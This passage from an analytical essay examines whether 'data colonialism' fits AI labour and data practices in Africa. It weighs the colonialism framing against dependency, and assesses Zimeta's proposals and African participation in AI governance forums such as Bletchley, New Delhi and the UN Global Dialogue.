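The most obvious objection is that no AI company has conquered or governed a country. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what colonialism did, which was to dispossess people, and not the violence it used. Hao still defends the comparison too, and told the AI Now Institute in 2026 that calling poorer countries "data rich" reinforces colonial dynamics. But a definition based on dispossession is so broad that it could cover nearly any unequal bargain, including the one with Finnish prisoners.

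A narrower version of the argument seems stronger to me than that, if one looks at where the work goes.

Scale AI first looked for workers in Kenya and the Philippines, where wages were low and people spoke excellent English. British and American rule had brought the language to these countries, so colonial history helps to explain who does this work. That history explains less about Venezuela, which has been independent for two centuries and became a source of cheap labour because its economy had recently collapsed.

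Defenders of the industry also point out that workers choose these jobs. Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale AI, said that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café was better than pulling a rickshaw. Some workers partly agree. Richard Mathenge, one of the Kenyan petitioners, remembered the Sama job as "our first, ideal job". But people with few options will accept poor terms, and the petitioners say they did not know what they would have to read. The comparison with forced labour is a bad one because they consented, but their consent does not make the terms fair.

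Whether the pay is better than local alternatives depends on which alternative is used for comparison. In 2023 Sama said that its salaries of $210 to $323 a month were more than double Kenya's minimum wage and "well above the living wage", according to Condia. Fairwork later confirmed that Sama paid more than the minimum wage but disputed the living-wage claim. The woman in Coda Story's report earned $180 a month, which was low even for Kenya but still an improvement for her. A better test would compare labellers with other Kenyan graduates, which neither survey did.

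African governments also make their own choices. President William Ruto of Kenya has promised a million jobs in digital services, and parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour abuses. Thirty-five workers challenged the bill in court. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, similarly complains in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments in the Global South give away educated labour without fighting for workers' protection.

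Colombia's labour ministry, by contrast, opened an investigation into Teleperformance after the $10-a-day report, as TIME reported, and in April 2023 the company signed an agreement that let its Colombian workers unionise. Zimeta's essay, published five months later, does not mention the investigation or the agreement. The case differs from colonialism in that a colonized people had no labour ministry of its own to turn to.

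African companies and researchers are building AI too. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news platform, describes Uganda's Sunbird AI, which gives away its tools for translation and planning electricity supply, and a Ugandan university team that predicts crop disease. UNESCO counted 112 AI applications and organisations in nine African countries. African developers work with far fewer resources than their foreign rivals, and the continent has an estimated 700,000 software developers, fewer than the Indian city of Bangalore. Local ownership doesn't remove the problem of extraction. Moiloa of Lelapa AI worries about how her own company can repay "the communities from whom we are extracting information".

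### Dependency as a better description

Some African-focused scholarship places more emphasis on dependency, where a poorer economy relies on a richer one that sets the terms. In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, Barrett (2026) writes that labels like "data colonialism" are inadequate. She draws on Walter Rodney, the historian who wrote *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa*, and compares data to cash crops. Foreign lenders pushed African countries to grow crops for export, and when prices fell, the growers suffered while the lenders were barely affected. Barrett fears the same for countries that collect data mainly to suit foreign companies.

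*Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024) keeps the colonial vocabulary, but much of its evidence is also about dependence. Foreign companies own much of the infrastructure that Africans use to go online, so people often have little choice but to use a foreign platform. Regulation is patchy too. By Salami's count, 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data-protection laws, and only 26 of those have an authority to enforce them.

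Dependency explains what happened in Nairobi better than extraction does. When Meta left, more than a thousand people lost their jobs, and the skills they had built up were of little use to other employers. If Meta had only been taking from its Kenyan workers, they should have been better off after it left. Barrett proposes breaking exploitative relationships with foreign technology companies and building African alternatives. Kinyua's association wants better conditions too, but after the layoffs it was also looking for new companies to come to Kenya and hire its members.

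## Proposals for change and who gets to decide

Zimeta's proposals are much less detailed than her criticisms. The only proposal in the 2023 essay that a government could turn into a rule is to make digital companies report on their environmental and social effects. Her other suggestions, in the essay and her earlier work at the ODI, are general directions more than policies. She favours informal policy tools, leadership by under-represented communities and a wider range of perspectives. The debate over who should sit in international AI forums comes from other people.

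### ESG reporting for the digital economy

In environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, companies disclose matters such as carbon emissions, working conditions and board oversight, including those in supply chains. Zimeta writes that traditional industries have ESG reporting to counter colonial legacies in their supply chains, and that the digital economy lacks an equivalent. This is a generous account of ESG reporting, which developed largely to help investors judge risk.

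She doesn't specify what companies should disclose, but her complaints suggest a list:

- **Labelling work:** how many people label data for the company, including through contractors, where they live, what they earn per hour compared with a local living wage, how long their contracts last, and what help they get with disturbing material.
- **Energy:** how much electricity and water the company uses to train and run its models, at which sites, and the resulting emissions.
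- **Affected communities:** which populations are missing from the training and test data, how much worse the models work for them, which customers use the models for surveillance, and how people can complain.

With disclosure like this, the public would have learned what Sama paid workers in Nairobi without an investigation by journalists. Labellers could also find out which client's model they were training.

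These things are hard to measure consistently. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ESG ratings of six agencies in a 2022 paper, *Aggregate Confusion*. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the divergence arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways, and most of the rest because they looked at different things. The same problem arises in data labelling, where Sama and Fairwork disagreed about whether the same salaries amounted to a living wage. A rule requiring companies to report hourly pay in each country would be more useful than one requiring a "social" score, because outsiders could then apply their own standard.

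Supply-chain data is also hard to put together. The Open Data Institute held a roundtable on this in September 2021, where Zimeta spoke. One question it published from the event was whether reporting that measures change differs from reporting that changes behaviour. Nobody has answered this for AI. A company could report its labellers' low pay every year without raising it, unless customers, investors or regulators reacted.

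Zimeta also overstates the gap in the rules. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023, covers companies based on their size, not their industry, so it can apply to a large AI company. Its standards include energy use, workers in the supply chain and affected communities, although companies may leave out topics they judge immaterial.

The rules have weakened since she wrote. In early 2026 the EU narrowed the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A headcount test suits AI badly, because a developer can have a small staff and thousands of contracted labellers. Smaller suppliers, some of which employ the labellers, can now refuse to hand over more than basic information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their energy consumption and show the record to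 regulators on request, but not to publish it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate-disclosure rule in court in March 2025.

ESG reporting is still Zimeta's most practical proposal. The easiest version would probably add a few questions about labelling to existing standards, but governments have recently been cutting such standards back.

### Soft policy tools and leapfrogging

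Zimeta discusses informal policy tools in a 2021 ODI blog post about race policy in the United Kingdom. The post responds to the Sewell report, in which a government commission expressed scepticism about structural racism in Britain. Zimeta considers the widespread criticism of the report credible and argues that organisations can reduce racial disparities without being limited by its recommendations.

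Only governments can use "hard" policy tools, such as legislation and taxation, which are slow and costly to change. Any organisation can quickly adopt "soft" tools, such as codes of ethics, toolkits and communities of practice, in which people who do similar work share methods. Zimeta's example is North Lanarkshire Council in Scotland, which was spending a lot of staff time on freedom-of-information requests and decided to publish more information before anybody asked for it.

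This distinction applies fairly well to AI in Africa. Kenya's Data Labelers Association can write its code of conduct, a soft tool, without waiting for a law. But soft tools depend on the goodwill of those who can ignore them. Sama's Fairwork score fell again despite the company's promises to Fairwork. By contrast, Teleperformance's agreement with its Colombian workers followed a government investigation, which is a hard tool.

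Zimeta's post also describes a problem with data about small groups. She had reported racist harassment at an organisation and later wanted to check that it had kept a record. Because she was the only ethnic minority person there, an answer to a freedom-of-information request would be too general to help, or the organisation could refuse the request to protect the victim's identity. If she asked for her own data, the organisation would redact it because it also concerned the harasser. Privacy rules can hide the mistreatment of the people they protect. The same could happen to a small language community or a handful of labellers in one office, and ESG rules would need to allow for this.

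Zimeta discusses low- and middle-income countries only briefly, near the end of the post. She notes growing interest in the idea that digital technology could let them "leapfrog" the usual stages of economic development. She adds that they might even overtake rich countries in some respects, because older infrastructure and systems don't hold them back in the same way. For example, mobile phones reached many African households that had never had a landline.

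Leapfrogging is harder with AI than with mobile phones, which replaced landlines, because AI still needs electricity, data centres and good records. Zimeta writes that available data makes leapfrogging possible, but her 2023 essay is largely about how little data exists on formerly colonized peoples. The two pieces are compatible only if someone fills the gaps in the data first. A country could instead move fast by buying a finished foreign product, but that would leave it with the dependence that Birhane and Barrett warn about.

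### Leadership by under-represented communities

Zimeta's interest in leadership is clearest in *Experimentalism and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Stiglich and Davies, 2022), the final report of an ODI project she led. In the foreword, she recalls joining LinkedIn to apply for a job at an education company, when she owned no laptop or smartphone. The site began to suggest research and strategy jobs at Google, and she credits its algorithm with her career in technology. She asks how else disenfranchised communities could use such tools "on our own terms, and as leaders in our own right".

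The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a name for the current wave of automation based on data and AI. Stiglich and Davies use "experimentalism" to mean making policy in repeated small steps so that it keeps adapting to new circumstances. Governments usually design a policy, then carry it out, then evaluate it, but experimentalists do all three at once, as British regulators did when they ran some stages of testing and approving Covid-19 vaccines in parallel. Stiglich and Davies distinguish experimentalism from controlled experiments.

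Around 250 people took part in nine roundtables between 2021 and 2022, with 18 partner organisations. The project had three workstreams, named after science-fiction writers:

| Workstream | Subject |
|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | The United Kingdom after Brexit |
| Ursula Le Guin | Marginalized communities in North America and Europe |
| Octavia Butler | The Global South |

Only the Butler workstream is directly about the Global South. Its three roundtables covered ESG data in supply chains, AI infrastructure, and how to evaluate digital development. Stiglich and Davies merge the findings of all three workstreams, so it is often unclear which community a finding came from, but they attribute some to the Butler discussions. Participants there criticized "rentier innovation", activity that big technology companies present as innovation but that strengthens their monopolies without creating new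 value. They suggested states might need to build more digital infrastructure themselves. They also discussed *buen vivir*, a South American philosophy of living well in community and in balance with nature, as another way to think about what data is for.

Another finding is that countries import values along with technology, so they should judge AI by local priorities. This idea probably comes partly from Angeline Wairegi of Strathmore University in Kenya, since the Open Data Institute lists much the same point among the questions raised by her June 2022 talk.

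The Le Guin workstream produced the finding most relevant to Zimeta's later essay. Aaron Franks, of the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, pointed out that disenfranchised groups are often over-represented in datasets because authorities have watched them against their will. Stiglich and Davies conclude that including people in data can do harm unless they also have a say in decisions about that data. The 2023 essay concentrates on missing data and leaves out this problem, which also arises outside North America, for example with the cameras in Johannesburg.

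It is unclear how far the project itself put the Global South in the lead. The Open Data Institute originally planned to explore leadership opportunities "for or by those communities", which are quite different things. Of the twelve guest speakers from outside the ODI who addressed the Butler roundtables, three appeared under institutions based in the Global South: Wairegi, Divine Fuh of the University of Cape Town and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab in India. None did in September 2021. Affiliation is a crude measure, since a researcher from Lagos or São Paulo may work in Ottawa or at Stanford, but these affiliations suggest that the institutions with the power to bring people together were mostly northern.

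Adjoa Anyimadu, an ODI policy associate, writes in the foreword that the team noticed a related problem. Data specialists from diaspora communities often came from elite networks in their home countries, so they could count as marginalized in London while having little in common with poor people in Accra or Nairobi. She calls this "elite capture", a term she takes from the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò.

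The final report has no list of recommendations. It concludes that policymakers need to get used to uncertainty and keep adapting, which is sensible but doesn't transfer any power. Experimentalism could even make things worse, as Stiglich and Davies recognise, because people in former colonies have often been the subjects of other people's experiments. Davies asks in the foreword, "who is experimenting and on whom?"

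### A wider range of perspectives

Zimeta's 2023 essay names three groups that already bring other perspectives into AI. The most developed work is *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), by two researchers at DeepMind and one at Oxford. Zimeta describes DeepMind researchers as finding tactics for "de-centring western norms", but the paper presents decentring as one of several views of decolonization, separate from its tactics. The tactics are a "critical technical practice", in which developers question their own assumptions while building a system; "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of power learn from those at the margins; and the renewal of political communities.

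The paper gives a good example of a problem the first tactic could catch. An American health algorithm selected patients for extra care based on their predicted medical costs. Black patients had lower health spending than other patients with the same needs, so the algorithm selected them less often. A developer who had asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness might have found the fault before any hospital used the system. This benefit depends on the employer letting someone ask the question and act on the answer, and nothing in the paper requires DeepMind to allow either.

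Mohamed and colleagues also give an African example. They write that Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, partly because data-protection law was weaker there, and meant to use them later in American and British elections. The Kenyan case weakens the example, because that vote came after both the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum and so can't have been a trial run for either. They also ask why the company's conduct attracted international attention only once it had affected Western democracies, which is still a fair question.

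Zimeta's second example is MozFest, a festival run by the Mozilla Foundation, where she says communities are developing decolonial alternatives to voice and facial-recognition technology. She probably means sessions like those Mozilla advertised in 2022, on languages that voice technology neglects and on police use of facial recognition in India. The programme describes these as discussions, so "developing alternatives" may be too strong.

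The third is the Indigenous Protocol and AI Working Group, which held two workshops in 2019 and later led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. The group asks what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI, and how to widen a debate dominated by "culturally homogeneous research labs". According to the P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design*, the group's participants came from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, a list that does not include Africa.

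All three groups can change what developers think about, but none can stop a product or raise a wage, so people usually look to governments for that.

### Attendance, agenda and outcome

Debates about inclusion often fail to distinguish between attending an international AI forum, having a say over what it discusses, and having power over the result. A country can have one of the first two without the next. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented, with richer countries shaping the debate more than others. The summits since then have done better on attendance than on sharing influence over the agenda or the result.

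Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They had little influence on the agenda. Britain, as host, had chosen to focus on the most capable AI models and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The summit's most concrete result came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies, which included no African government, backed a plan for states to test new models.

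In February 2026 the summit series reached New Delhi, its first host city in the Global South. India could set the agenda, and it gave much more prominence to access to AI resources and social benefit. The summit's commitments were voluntary, as they had been at Bletchley. India's control of the agenda also didn't give African countries control over it. India has a large technology industry, and its interests will sometimes differ from Rwanda's.

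The AI governance forum open to the most countries is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states may take part, 54 of them African. A 40-member scientific panel, chosen with regional balance in mind, supplies evidence, which gives researchers from poorer countries a way to influence the agenda. But the Dialogue, where African states have their largest presence, also has the least power to compel governments. Its terms provide for a summary of the discussion, not for binding decisions.

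Countries do have some power, because they can refuse to sign agreements. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they thought it ignored their priorities. This kept them free of its commitments, but other countries went ahead without them.

### The case for large forums and the case for small ones

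One argument for inclusion is that people in Nairobi are more likely than outsiders to know what a labelling contract does to workers there. Another is that rules made by a few countries tend to spread to people who never consented to them. Mohamed and colleagues warn that other jurisdictions may copy governance guidelines that don't fit their needs, and that early movers gain a lasting advantage. Wiaterek's *New Global Governance Window* draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who sees development as the growth of people's real freedoms. On this view, badly governed AI can deprive people in the Global South of things they could otherwise do or be, and their exclusion from governance forums adds to the disadvantage.

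There is also a serious case for small forums. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. Stopping one of them from releasing a dangerous system requires agreement among the governments that regulate them, and Rwanda's agreement makes little difference. Each extra participant adds priorities and makes confidential information harder to share. One finding from the roundtable on global data governance where Zimeta gave a keynote was that multilateral organisations adapt slowly.

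This case is strong for emergencies and for technical limits on the most advanced models, but much weaker for labour, data and dependence. The US and Chinese governments have no special knowledge of those harms and may gain from leaving them unaddressed. A small group's agreement would also affect everyone else, who would have to live with models built to its rules.

African critics say that attendance has done too little to change which harms count. At a roundtable on 20 February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, described outcomes that Africa should want to avoid. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), they included systems that create dependency instead of building capacity, and the extraction of African data while the value goes elsewhere. Neither was central at Bletchley in 2023. Thigo was able to raise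 them at an event on "safe and trusted AI", which suggests that the discussion has widened somewhat since then, though the binding decisions haven't followed.

Giving a government a seat also doesn't guarantee that the people Zimeta writes about are represented. Kenya signed the Bletchley declaration, but critics accuse its government of siding with Meta against Kenyan moderators. Anyimadu has the same worry about elites on a smaller scale. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* partly addresses this problem by asking that the Dialogue's outcomes include commitments from technology companies and community movements as well as states. It also calls for a global fund to build computing capacity in the Global South, which would give poorer countries a more lasting benefit than a chance to speak. Finally, it asks for sessions to be held in places that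 African participants can get to.
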